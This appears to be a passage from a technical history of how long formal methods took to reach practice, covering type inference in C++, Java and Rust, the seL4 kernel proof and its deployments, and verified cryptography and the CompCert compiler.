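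C and C++ had both dropped that rule by 1999. Meanwhile, programmers were using templates, C++'s form of polymorphism, to build expressions whose types were so long that writing them out became a burden. David Abrahams raised the problem with the standards committee in October 2001, and the committee's evolution group unanimously approved `auto` in October 2004 (Järvi, Stroustrup and Dos Reis, 2004, *Deducing the type of variable from its initializer expression*). Järvi and colleagues were on the fourth revision of the proposal by April 2006, and the feature became standard in C++11, 27 years after Stroustrup had it working. The first 15 of those years were spent waiting for the old C rule to disappear, and the other 12 included several years of committee work.

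Goetz (2016), in *JEP 286*, proposed letting Java programmers write `var` in place of a local variable's type. He observed that nearly all the other popular languages of Java's kind, including C++, C#, Scala and Go, had something similar, and that the feature should no longer be controversial. His team scanned Java's own code base and found that 13% of local variable declarations could not use `var`. A scan of about 100 popular open-source projects gave nearly the same result. A prototype was ready within days of the proposal, and Goetz dates the release, in Java 10, to March 2018.

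Java's designers chose not to take inference further. In messages on the project's mailing list, archived by OpenJDK (2016), Goetz considered letting every assignment to a variable contribute to its type, as a global method would. If a program set x to a text and, several hundred lines later, to a whole number, the compiler would look for a type that covers both. In Java this is a contrived combination of several general types that no programmer would write. An error could then appear far from the line that caused it, which Goetz called "action at a distance". Under the rule Java adopted, x is a text from its first line, and the compiler reports the later assignment as the mistake.

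He also excluded the types of fields and methods, because other programs rely on them. If the compiler inferred those types, a small edit inside one program could silently change a type and break another program compiled earlier. This objection applies fully to Hindley–Milner inference, which can leave every function without a written type.

Type inference also raised worries about readability. *Local Variable Type Inference* (Goetz and Marks, 2019) defends `var` by arguing that a variable's name and initial value often help a reader more than its type does. *Type Inference Was a Mistake* (borretti.me) objects that an editor can display inferred types, but a book or a diff cannot. Milner had already written in 1978 that one could argue convincingly for requiring written types, though he found it convenient to leave them out.

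These reasons for keeping inference narrow do not fully explain the delay. Goetz does not explain in his proposal why Java waited until 2016 for a feature that could be prototyped so quickly, and nothing in `var` depended on research from the intervening years. Stroustrup attributes the delay in C++ to compatibility with existing code.

### The languages closest to the original

Outside the ML family and Haskell, Rust's type inference has stayed closest to Milner's. *Type inference* in the rustc-dev-guide describes the compiler's method as the standard Hindley–Milner algorithm with extensions. If a programmer creates an empty list and adds a string to it on the next line, the Rust compiler infers from the second line that it is a list of strings. Java's compiler uses only the first line. By Goetz's account, `var x = new ArrayList<>()` produces an error in most cases, and otherwise a list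 of the most general kind of object.

Rust can do this because it has hardly any subtyping. According to *Subtyping and variance*, a page of the Rust Reference, the only kind concerns lifetimes, which describe how long a piece of data stays valid. Otherwise, one type can stand in for another only if the two are equal, so the compiler can mostly solve equations. Rust still requires programmers to write the types of a function's inputs and output, so inference works only within each function. Apple's Swift also solves type equations in a way close to Hindley–Milner, but it has subtyping and overloading, and its designers mostly confined inference to a single statement.

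### Twenty-nine years, or more than forty-eight?

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Milner's paper (1978) | Java, C++ or C# adopts the full algorithm | Unfinished, about 48 years so far |
| Milner's paper | Rust 1.0, with an extended version (2015) | 37 years |
| Milner's paper | Variables without written types in C# 3.0 (2007) | 29 years |
| Milner's paper | The same in C++11 (2011) | 33 years |
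| Milner's paper | The same in Java 10 (2018) | 40 years |
| Local type inference (1997) | C# 3.0 | 10 years |
| Local type inference | Java 10 | 21 years |

The first row, global inference, will probably never be completed. Java's designers rejected it on purpose, and a language with pervasive subtyping has good reasons to do the same. The weaker version is a better measure of how long mainstream programmers waited for the benefit of type inference, because it removes most of the annotations that Pierce and Turner considered silly. By that measure, type inference first reached a mainstream product in 2007, 29 years after the idea, and its use became routine in popular typed languages sometime between then and 2018.

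The lag may be shorter than 29 years. Java's compiler has inferred the type arguments of polymorphic calls since 2004, and C++ compilers did so for templates well before that. This was the most common kind of inference in Pierce and Turner's sample, and using its arrival as the end point gives a lag of 26 years or less.

The 29 years also don't measure how long it took to turn Milner's theory into engineering. Stroustrup's 1984 compiler shows that `var` and `auto` don't require Milner's algorithm. Local type inference did draw on the ML tradition, and C# 3.0 appeared 10 years after it was published. But Pierce and Turner said that one of its two techniques was already well known as folklore, and a compiler team might have built something like it years earlier if researchers had been less occupied with complete inference.

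Local type inference gives up only convenience. If the compiler cannot find a type, the programmer must write one, and the compiler then checks the program against the same rules as before. By contrast, a static analyser that is allowed to miss errors has given up the guarantee that made a sound analyser valuable. It is therefore reasonable to count the arrival of weaker type inference as the arrival of type inference, but it would be wrong to do the same for Hoare's assertions when developers merely run them as tests.

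That argument assumes that the inference in real compilers is correct, and the evidence for this lagged far behind adoption. Pierce and Turner proved properties of a small model language, and Xue and colleagues say its rules were more restrictive than those in practical compilers. In January 2026, they published what they believe is the first machine-checked treatment of local type inference, 28 years after the method appeared and long after millions of programmers had begun relying on it.

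## How long did seL4 take to go from proof to deployment?

The operating system kernel seL4 had a machine-checked proof before any product relied on it, unlike type inference. Researchers in Sydney finished the proof in July 2009. An unmanned helicopter flew with seL4 in 2015, and the Chinese carmaker NIO began mass-producing a car that uses it in 2024. seL4 therefore took about 15 years to get from proof to customers. But NIO's version includes code that the proof doesn't cover, so there may still be no mass-produced product with a fully verified kernel.

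### What a microkernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware, so a fault anywhere in it can crash the computer or let an attacker take it over. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, points out in *seL4* (2026) that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and, at the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, contain thousands of bugs.

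A microkernel keeps only the essentials in the privileged part of the operating system, such as dividing up memory, switching between programs and passing messages. File storage, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps them apart. Microkernels date from the 1970s, but early ones were slow because every request for a service required a message. According to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, Jochen Liedtke's L4 kernel made these messages 10 to 20 times faster in 1993. seL4 belongs to the L4 family and has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language (instructions specific to one kind of chip).

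seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token, held by the kernel on a program's behalf, that permits certain actions on one object, such as reading a particular piece of memory. Suppose a drone runs its camera software and its flight controls on the same computer. If the camera software has no capability for the flight controls' memory, an attacker who takes over the camera still cannot change the flight controls. This protection depends on the kernel enforcing the rules without a single exploitable mistake, which is why a proof is worth having.

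### What the proof establishes

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a Haskell prototype, defines how each operation does it. The third description is the C code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code refines the executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows.

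One example is the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread (a strand of a program) runs next. Suppose thread A has priority 1, thread B has priority 3, and thread C has priority 5 but is not ready to run because it is waiting for data.

| Description | Rule for choosing | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any ready thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing | A, B or idle |
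| Executable specification | Search from the highest priority down and take the first ready thread | B |
| C code | The same search, with pointers and tightly packed data | B |

The C code can only choose B, and the abstract specification allows B, so refinement holds for this step. If a programmer forgot to check whether a thread was ready, the code would choose C. The specification does not allow C, so the proof would fail at that point.

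A real proof has to cover every step from every state. Let R be a relation that matches each state of the C code with the abstract states that describe it. The researchers had to show that whenever R matches a state s with an abstract state σ, and the kernel can move from s to s′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that R matches with s′. By induction, if the kernel starts in a matched state, every run of the C code corresponds to a run that the specification allows. Abstract interpretation relies on a similar inclusion, but people wrote seL4's specification and most of its proof.

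The abstract scheduler is deliberately loose, so a kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it, although the computer would never do any work. The C code also refines the executable specification, which rules this out by fixing an order of priority. Still, the theorem cannot show that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that errors are easier to find in the abstract specification, which is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation.

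The theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Under its assumptions, no request from a program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or make it read past the end of a buffer. Later proofs showed that seL4 can also prevent programs from changing data (integrity) or learning its contents (confidentiality) without authorisation.

### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, compiler and assembly code were correct. It also left out the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel when the computer is switched on, so Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The startup code matters because the proof is by induction, which must begin from a state in which the kernel matches its specification.

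The compiler was a serious gap because the team used GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the C standard is ambiguous enough that a compiler could interpret a program differently from the proof. In 2013 the researchers completed a way to avoid having to trust the compiler for one kind of chip. According to microkerneldude, a blog by one of the developers, an automatic tool translates both the C code and the compiled machine code into a common language that represents the program's flow of control, then proves that the two behave the same way. If the compiler introduced an error, the check would fail.

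Other assumptions remain in 2026. Heiser lists the startup code, a simplified model of the caches and of memory translation, and the restriction to a single processor core. The proofs also don't cover information leaks through timing, as when one program infers another's activity from how long its own memory accesses take. Nor do they protect against hardware misbehaviour, such as bits in memory flipping when an attacker repeatedly reads neighbouring cells.

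### What it cost

| Part of the work | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Design, prototype and C code | 8,700 lines of C | 2.2 person-years |
| Tools, libraries and methods for the proof | Not counted separately | 9 person-years |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 55,000 lines | Less than 3 person-years |

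The proof came to 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated proofs, or about 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, nine times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected that a second team could verify a similar kernel in 6 person-years, because the tools now existed. They also compared their cost with that of conventional high-security certification, which by a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line would come to $87 million for seL4 and give much weaker assurance.

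Student projects and work on a version for another kind of chip had uncovered 16 defects in the code before the C verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them simple typos. The kernel also remained fast. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a hand-tuned relative, though the 224-cycle version was not yet part of the verified code.

Changing a verified kernel can take a lot of proof work. When the team added a faster way for programs to reply to messages, it altered less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof, 17% of the original proof effort. The new feature broke properties that proofs throughout the kernel depended on. Heiser says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years, compared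 with 11 for seL4's own proof.

### From Sydney to a helicopter

The project began in 2004, when Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone, who worked on kernels, teamed up with Gerwin Klein, who led the verification. seL4 Foundation slides list 2004 as a pilot and 2005 as the start of the full project. The team finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when it replaced the last placeholder. UCLA's Secure Unix project had attempted kernel verification by a similar method in the late 1970s, and counting from then would add about 30 years to every lag measured from the proof.

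The first large trial was HACMS, a programme on hacker-resistant vehicles that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. According to DARPA, its "red team" of professional hackers could take control of the vehicles remotely when the programme began. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records that seL4 was running on the helicopter's platform by March 2014 and controlled the mission computer during a flight in July 2015.

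In the final demonstration, the red team attacked again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the hackers had built a virus to enter through a USB port normally used for storing flight data. They had access to the camera feed and could crash the virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) that ran the camera's software, but they could not get from there to the flight mission.

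This is good evidence that isolation worked in a realistic system, and it is more informative than a test run by seL4's own developers. It is weaker evidence for the proof, because these hackers only failed to find a way through in the time they had, and an unverified kernel might also have survived. The helicopter was not a product that anyone could buy, so the 2015 flight does not count as a first use.

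### Who would maintain it?

Companies could not freely use or modify seL4 for the first five years after its proof. On 29 July 2014, the proof's fifth anniversary, Heiser (2014) announced that the group had released the kernel and its proofs as open-source software. The seL4 Foundation says the earlier proprietary licence hindered adoption.

The foundation dates from April 2020. CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* (2020) describes it as an independent body to fund and steer the kernel. CSIRO is Australia's national science agency, and its digital research arm, Data61, was a founding member. A year later the original team split up. The Trustworthy Systems group continued at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), the leaders of the proof work founded a company called Proofcraft, and other experts joined Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4. The usual explanation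 is that CSIRO stopped funding the group, but the foundation's history gives no reason for the split.

A reasonable product date for seL4 is 2020 or 2021, 11 or 12 years after the proof, because Proofcraft began offering commercial support in 2021. An open-source release alone is not enough to set the product date.

### Which deployments are real?

NIO started with two or three engineers, who built a prototype on seL4 in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 the company announced that cars would follow the next year (Brecknell, *NIO announces seL4-based SkyOS operating system*). Qu (2024), in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, reports that the team had grown to about 40 people and that the ONVO L60 went into mass production in September 2024. In that car the seL4-based system handles vehicle body control, which usually includes doors, windows and lights. Heiser says NIO has since extended it to refreshed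 versions of several models.

SkyOS is a family of software, and only part of it is built on seL4, so the larger numbers for NIO may include cars without seL4. Qu's talk mentions more than 600,000 NIO vehicles but gives no separate figure for seL4, and other parts of SkyOS had been shipping since 2022, two years before the part built on seL4. ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) reports SkyOS in cars from all three of the company's brands, but does not establish that all of those cars use seL4.

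The evidence for other uses is thinner:

| Use | Date | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIO's ONVO L60 | September 2024 | Product in customers' hands |
| Defence and national security systems | By April 2020 | Developers report them in use, without naming a system |
| MEP's SureVoice, for communication between aircraft and the ground | By 2025 | Announced product |
| Boeing's Little Bird | July 2015 | Demonstration |
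| DARPA's drone, open to attack at the DEF CON hacker conference | August 2021 | Demonstration |
| Collins Aerospace's RapidEdge mission system | 2025 | Trial |

CSIRO mentioned defence deployments in its 2020 announcement. If CSIRO was right, seL4 was first used at most 11 years after the proof, but outsiders can't check what those systems relied on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, provides some independent support. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the agency began studying seL4 in 2016 and has worked on several real deployments, though the abstract doesn't identify them. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes its work on RapidEdge, part of a later DARPA programme, as an initial integration.

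### Phones, cars and the proof

The billions of devices sometimes credited to seL4 are phones that ran OKL4, an earlier relative in the L4 family. microkerneldude's *10 years seL4 still the best still getting better* (2019) puts OKL4 on billions of Qualcomm modem chips, and says that another L4 descendant runs in the Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that guards its most sensitive data. Neither is the kernel that Klein's team verified. Their use shows that companies would ship a small, fast microkernel, but it is not evidence that anyone waited for a proof. OKL4's success may even suggest that customers weren't waiting for verification.

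Far fewer products run seL4, and Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads it does not necessarily have a verified kernel. The proofs hold for particular combinations of chip and settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set of properties, down to the machine code, for one 32-bit Arm board. For 64-bit x86 chips, the kind in most PCs and servers, it lists only functional correctness of the C code, excluding the optimised route for passing messages. None of the configurations covers the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device such as a network card may write to.

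*Bridging Academia and Industry* (Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy, 2024) reports that testing the whole operating system of NIO's car turned up about 3,000 defects, of which only two were in the seL4 kernel. The result is impressive, though the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the proofs, because a kernel of some 10,000 lines has fewer places for bugs than everything built on top of it. Both kernel bugs were in code for running on several cores, which NIO was using but the proofs do not cover. NIO's engineers wanted a verified multicore kernel, and in 2026 that verification was still in progress.

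When seL4 runs on several cores, it normally uses a lock that lets only one core run kernel code at a time. Most of the single-core reasoning may therefore carry over to NIO's kernel, but nobody has proved this, and one of the two bugs was in the lock.

The seL4 Foundation reports in *seL4 News* that version 17.0.0, released in 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. Some of the fixes affected security. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the problems.

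| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project (2004) | Proof finished, the tool date (2009) | 5 years |
| Proof finished | Machine code verified (2013) | 4 years |
| Proof finished | Little Bird flies with seL4 (2015) | 6 years |
| Proof finished | Defence use, if CSIRO's account is right (by 2020) | At most 11 years |
| Proof finished | Commercial support (2020 or 2021) | 11 or 12 years |
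| Proof finished | NIO's first seL4 car (2024) | 15 years |
| Proof finished | A publicly identified mass-market product that the proofs fully cover | Unfinished, more than 17 years |

Heiser's list of deployments doesn't give exact configurations, so the last row could change if a company disclosed its own. Secret defence systems may also have reached this point years ago.

### Why did companies wait?

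NIO went from prototype to mass production in about three years, as long as the Astrée team took to get from the start of programming to first use at Airbus. So about 12 of the 15 years passed before NIO began. Heiser blames the delay on how hard it is to build anything on a bare microkernel. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, and he calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Designing a good system around it takes rare expertise. He says most successful deployments came either from close collaboration with seL4's creators or from companies that hired several UNSW graduates.

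NIO's experience fits this description. Dhammika Elkaduwe, one of the engineers who reported on its system, had co-written the 2009 paper. The team had to build its own servers for files, devices and networking, as well as a layer that imitates the standard functions existing software depends on. Its engineers judged that turning the prototype into a product was at least ten times harder than building the prototype. Qu describes the shortage of developers with microkernel experience as a continuing problem. But Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of rebuilding Little Bird's software, so outsiders can learn to use seL4, at least with its creators on the same project.

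Heiser thinks ready-made operating systems on top of seL4 now remove this barrier. His group develops one of them, LionsOS. A second-year student wrote a fast network driver for it in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the group's own university. Products shipped on these systems by companies without such connections would be a better test, but so far there is little public evidence of any.

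Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist at Kry10, is harsher. In his abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, he calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted" and blames researchers for promising too much, making tools that are painful to use, and staying in the lab instead of supporting customers as their systems change. This is close to Kurshan's account of chip design, in which habits and support mattered more than technology. Kry10 sells such support, so Dehnel-Wild has an interest in his conclusion, as Heiser does in his.

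Both accounts understate the gap between what the proofs covered and what customers needed. Carmakers want to run critical and less critical tasks on one processor, with a guaranteed share of its time for each. seL4 gained a scheduler for this in 2018. Proofcraft finished proving that version functionally correct about eight years later, in 2026, and so far only for RISC-V chips. Verifying this major feature took that long even with an existing proof and an experienced team. Servers, including those that run AI models, need many cores, and the summit abstracts describe seL4's use in large server systems as underexplored.

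Certification is another obstacle. The organisers of a panel at the same summit described a deadlock in which nobody invests in maturing the technology without a market, the market doesn't develop unless authorities require the technology, and authorities won't require it until it is mature. COSPAN had faced much the same problem at AT&T.

European regulation may be starting to ease this deadlock. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and standards bodies are writing detailed rules for operating systems under it. June Andronick, of Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, says early drafts of these rules did not mention formal verification, so a company with a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that scans for memory errors. The drafters have accepted her three proposals to add proofs of correctness,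 integrity and confidentiality. The standard is not yet final, and the act does not apply in full until December 2027.

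## How quickly were verified cryptography and a verified compiler adopted?

Verified cryptographic code reached users much faster than seL4 did. Researchers described HACL*, a library of such code, in March 2017, and Firefox shipped part of it that November. Two months later Google shipped code from a similar project, Fiat Cryptography, in its Chrome browser. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, took 11 years to go from its first major paper to a certified industrial use. All three projects built on much older work on proof, and each lag is longer than 30 years if counted from that work.

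### Arithmetic that is easy to get wrong

To open a secure connection, a browser and a server have to agree on a secret key while others may be listening. One popular method, Curve25519, does this with arithmetic on whole numbers below 2²⁵⁵ − 19, wrapping around to zero after the largest, as a clock does. These numbers are too long for a processor's 64-bit registers, so fast programs split each one into five 51-bit parts. The spare bits in each register let the program put off carrying from one part to the next.

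The trick also works in decimal. Adding 478 and 356 part by part gives 7, 12 and 14, which stand for 700 + 120 + 14 = 834. The program can leave the 12 and the 14 alone and carry later. For Curve25519, the number that the parts a₀ to a₄ stand for is

eval(a) = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄,

and adding part by part gives a result c with eval(c) = eval(a) + eval(b), provided that no sum aᵢ + bᵢ reaches 2⁶⁴. A program that puts off carrying for too long breaks this condition, and the part wraps around, as the midpoint sum did in binary search.

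In 2014 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, reported a different error in his own widely used Curve25519 program. It skipped a step that reduces the result to below 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The unreduced result is equivalent to the correct one, just as 15 and 3 are the same hour on a clock, but two computers that build a key from the digits would end up with different keys. Langley then tried to prove that his code had no such errors, but gave up when the available tools could not prove even the addition code correct.

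### HACL* in Firefox

Three years later, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *HACL*, presented the first complete proof of a C implementation of Curve25519. They wrote the specification and the program in F*, a language whose type checker uses an automatic solver to verify detailed claims about code. The 73-line specification follows the published standard. Another tool translated the program into 798 lines of C.

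They proved that the code never accesses invalid memory, that it computes what the standard requires for every input, and that it never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address. The last property blocks some timing attacks. For example, a multiplication routine that stops early when one number is zero gives the right answer, but its running time can reveal something about the key. The proofs assume that F*'s checker, the solver, the translator and the C compiler work correctly.

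The whole library has about 7,200 lines of C, close to the size of seL4, but it needed only about three lines of source and proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. Simple ciphers took about a person-week each, and algorithms that need large-number arithmetic took several person-months. The specifications came from published standards, and the solver automated much of the detailed reasoning.

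Speed had been the main problem. Members of the same group had verified Curve25519 in 2016, but Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues reported in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* that this version suffered a slowdown of more than a hundredfold. *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017) described the translation into C that removed the slowdown. The proof also made the code faster by showing that one carrying step in every multiplication was unnecessary.

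Mozilla (2017) announced on 13 September that the verified code was in Firefox's test version. The verified code performed 19,500 key calculations per second, compared with 15,100 for the old code. Mozilla called this "almost 20%" faster, but its figures give 29%. Willison (2017) recorded on 16 November that the verified version had shipped in Firefox 57, about eight months after the March paper.

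*HACL in Mozilla Firefox*, a set of slides by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2018), lists Mozilla's strict conditions: generally no loss of speed, code that people can read and review, an unchanged interface, and proof checking built into the normal development process. Reviewers had the team remove unreachable code and choose better variable names. Mozilla had also helped fund the research, and its engineers saw verification as a way to improve an old library step by step instead of rewriting it. Firefox 60 added two more verified algorithms, and CryptoID's *Performance Improvements via Formally Verified Cryptography in Firefox* lists improvements up to Firefox 79.

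### Fiat Cryptography in Chrome

HACL* shares some proofs between algorithms, but Fiat Cryptography takes this much further. Erbsen and colleagues noticed that earlier researchers had needed 27 times as many assertions to verify multiplication for 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for the smaller prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the method was the same. They wrote the method once, for numbers split into any number of parts, and proved it correct in Coq, a proof assistant that helps people write proofs and checks each step. Coq then specialises the method to a particular prime and number of parts, which removes the code for the general case and leaves a plain sequence of additions and multiplications.

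The last step uses abstract interpretation with intervals to choose a register size for each result. If two inputs can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can be 2³², one more than a 32-bit register can hold, so the compiler assigns it 64 bits. With one proof for the general method and one for this compiler, the team produced fast code for 80 primes. Users have to trust Coq's small proof checker, a short program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.

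A licence notice in Utzig's *Add third_party/fiat from boringssl* dates the Fiat Cryptography project to 2015 and 2016. Google added the project's Curve25519 arithmetic to BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome and Android, in time for Chrome 64 in January 2018. Code for P-256, then the most widely used curve, followed in Chrome 65. The project's paper did not appear at a conference until 2019, but a version was available by early 2018, so the lag from publication to first use was close to zero. The lag from the start of the project was two or three years.

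Andres Erbsen, the paper's first author, made several of the changes himself, from a Google address. The proof of the new arithmetic assumes that the inputs stay within certain limits, and Erbsen (2017), in *curve25519*, found that code elsewhere in the library broke those limits. He had to fix that code first, because otherwise Google would have shipped the arithmetic without the proof's guarantee applying to it.

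Google was also more willing than Mozilla to accept slower code. Erbsen (2017), in *ec/p256.c*, measured no clear change in speed for P-256 on 64-bit machines, but key exchange on 32-bit machines became 40% slower. He attributed the slowdown to replacing variable-time code with constant-time code. Google merged the change anyway, but kept an older, unverified assembly version of P-256 as an option for servers, where speed matters most and engineers can install fixes quickly.

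Later the BoringSSL developers used the generator without consulting its inventors. They combined its output with handwritten lookup tables, and signing with a related algorithm sped up from 7,655 to 19,753 signatures per second, according to BoringSSL. The tables probably account for most of the speedup, but the generator let the developers change the arithmetic without reviewing assembly code again.

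Jason Donenfeld, who develops the networking program WireGuard and was outside both projects, also found the code fast. He reported in *new 25519 measurements of formally verified implementations* that HACL* took about 10% fewer processor cycles than Langley's 64-bit code on one laptop. Fiat's code took 43% fewer than Langley's 32-bit version. WireGuard adopted verified 64-bit and 32-bit code in January 2018.

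Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of the secure connections opened by web browsers used their code. Later slides, *Fiat Cryptography*, put the share at "probably over 95%". Both estimates come from the inventors, but the first is easy to reproduce by multiplying Chrome's market share (about 60%) by the share of connections that used one of the two curves (90%).

### CompCert and the proof that stops at C

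Both projects produce C code, which a compiler can still translate incorrectly. When Erbsen's team first ran its P-256 code, one version of the popular compiler GCC had compiled it into a program that gave wrong answers, and a version of another compiler crashed.

Suppose a compiler tries to speed up `x / 2` by shifting the bits of x one place to the right. This works for 6, which becomes 3. For −3 the shift gives −2, but C rounds toward zero, so the answer should be −1. A correct compiler adds 1 to negative numbers before shifting. If the compiler's programmer misses this case, checking the C code won't reveal the error.

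CompCert's theorem rules out such errors. For a source program S and the machine code M that CompCert produces from it, the theorem is

behaviours(M) ⊆ behaviours(S), provided that S has no undefined behaviour.

A behaviour here is what an outsider can observe, such as the program's outputs and whether it stops. The inclusion is the same kind of refinement as in seL4, but it holds for every program the compiler accepts, so users don't have to prove anything themselves. The proviso covers the runtime errors that Astrée can rule out, so the two tools complement each other.

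The theorem also allows the compiler to stop without producing code. A CompCert developer, replying to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, mentioned cases where it stopped with an internal error after a new integer type had complicated the compiler. These errors inconvenience users but never give them wrong code.

The best independent test of CompCert came from the University of Utah, where Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert at first, crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others. But none of CompCert's wrong-code errors were in the middle part of the compiler, where the proof applied and where other compilers had many. By early 2011, after about six years of processor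 time, they could find no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version, according to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019). Random tests can't establish that there are none, but the same tests found wrong-code errors in every other compiler.

Industry took years to rely on the verified compiler CompCert. Xavier Leroy published the proof of its back end in 2006. Airbus engineers worked with him to evaluate it for flight-control software, and *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) reported the results. By 2016 AbsInt, which sells Astrée, was also selling CompCert. In November 2017 the German engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert under a nuclear safety standard, for a controller for the diesel engines that supply emergency power to nuclear plants (AbsInt, 2018).

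Civil aviation took longer still. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, CompCert passed qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft at the beginning of 2026. AbsInt says this was the first time that makers of critical avionics could count the use of a compiler toward certification, which lets them drop some tests of the machine code. Airbus had evaluated CompCert 14 years earlier and now uses it on undisclosed projects, so the first use could have come before 2026.

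### Which conditions made adoption quick?

| | HACL* in Firefox | Fiat in BoringSSL | CompCert in certified products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part replaced | One algorithm, now 798 lines of C | Arithmetic inside a few algorithms | The compiler for an entire product |
| Change for surrounding software | None, same interface | Callers had to respect input limits | A new compiler and new evidence for certification |
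| Speed against the old code | 29% faster | Mostly equal or faster, 40% slower in one case | About 28% less processor load, according to one user |
| Who decided | Mozilla's security engineers | Google's BoringSSL team | The manufacturer, subject to outside assessment |
| First paper to first known use | 8 months | About zero | 11 years (nuclear), 20 years (aviation) |

Speed clearly mattered to Mozilla, and Google would not have adopted code a hundred times slower either. But what counts as fast depends on the code being replaced. A user quoted by Indes, which resells CompCert, measured a 28% lower processor load than with a conventional compiler. Yet HACL*'s Curve25519 ran about six times slower when compiled with CompCert instead of GCC, largely because CompCert lacked 128-bit integers. Makers of safety-critical systems often avoid aggressive optimisation, so CompCert was competing with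 much slower code there.

CompCert differs from the other two cases in several ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of certification. Certification is still a plausible reason for much of the difference in adoption time. Browser makers can replace faulty code in their next update without outside approval, while a manufacturer of nuclear safety equipment has to convince an assessor before delivery. Before CompCert, MTU relied on a conventional compiler with a long record of use, and a new tool has no such record.

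seL4 met almost none of these conditions, but it protects everything that runs on the computer. HACL* and Fiat protect only a small part of a browser, and an attacker who finds a memory error elsewhere in Firefox gains nothing less because its key exchange is correct. Mozilla and Google could adopt the proofs quickly partly because they covered so little.

All three cases are successes, so they show that a lag of months is possible but not how often it happens.

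### Counting from the tools

These short lags are measured from a time when the proof tools were already good. CompCert and Fiat rely on Coq, which researchers began developing in 1984. Fiat chooses register sizes using the Cousots' interval analysis, and the preconditions and postconditions that F* checks go back to Hoare.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hoare's paper (1969) | HACL* in Firefox (2017) | 48 years |
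| The Cousots' interval analysis (1976) | Fiat in Chrome (2018) | 42 years |
| Work on Coq begins (1984) | Fiat in Chrome | 34 years |
| Work on Coq begins | CompCert in nuclear equipment (2017) | 33 years |
| Work on Coq begins | CompCert in civil avionics (2026) | 42 years |

The figures in months are the better guide for applying an existing proof tool to a small component, and those in decades for a plan that needs a new kind of tool. Astrée's three years of programming likewise followed a quarter of a century of theory.

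Langley's attempt in 2014 failed because the tools he tried could not yet do the proof. He met nearly every other condition for quick adoption. His component was small, he had written the code himself, and his company could ship a replacement to millions of people without outside approval.

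## What filled the years between idea and use?

In most of these cases, the longest wait was for a tool or proof that could handle a real product. Once it existed, Airbus and the browser makers relied on it within about a year, but the first use that outsiders could confirm came 15 years later for seL4 and 11 years later for CompCert.

| Case | Idea date | Tool date | First use | Product date | Routine use | Idea to tool | Tool to first use |
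|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation (Astrée) | 1976 | 2003 | 2004 | 2009 | After 2004 at Airbus, unknown elsewhere | 27 years | 1 year |
| Abstract interpretation (PolySpace) | 1976 | By 1999 | Unknown | 1999 | Unknown | At most 23 years | Unknown |
| Model checking of chips | 1981 | 1989 | 1989 | 1996 to 1998 | Early 2000s for complex processors | 8 years | None |
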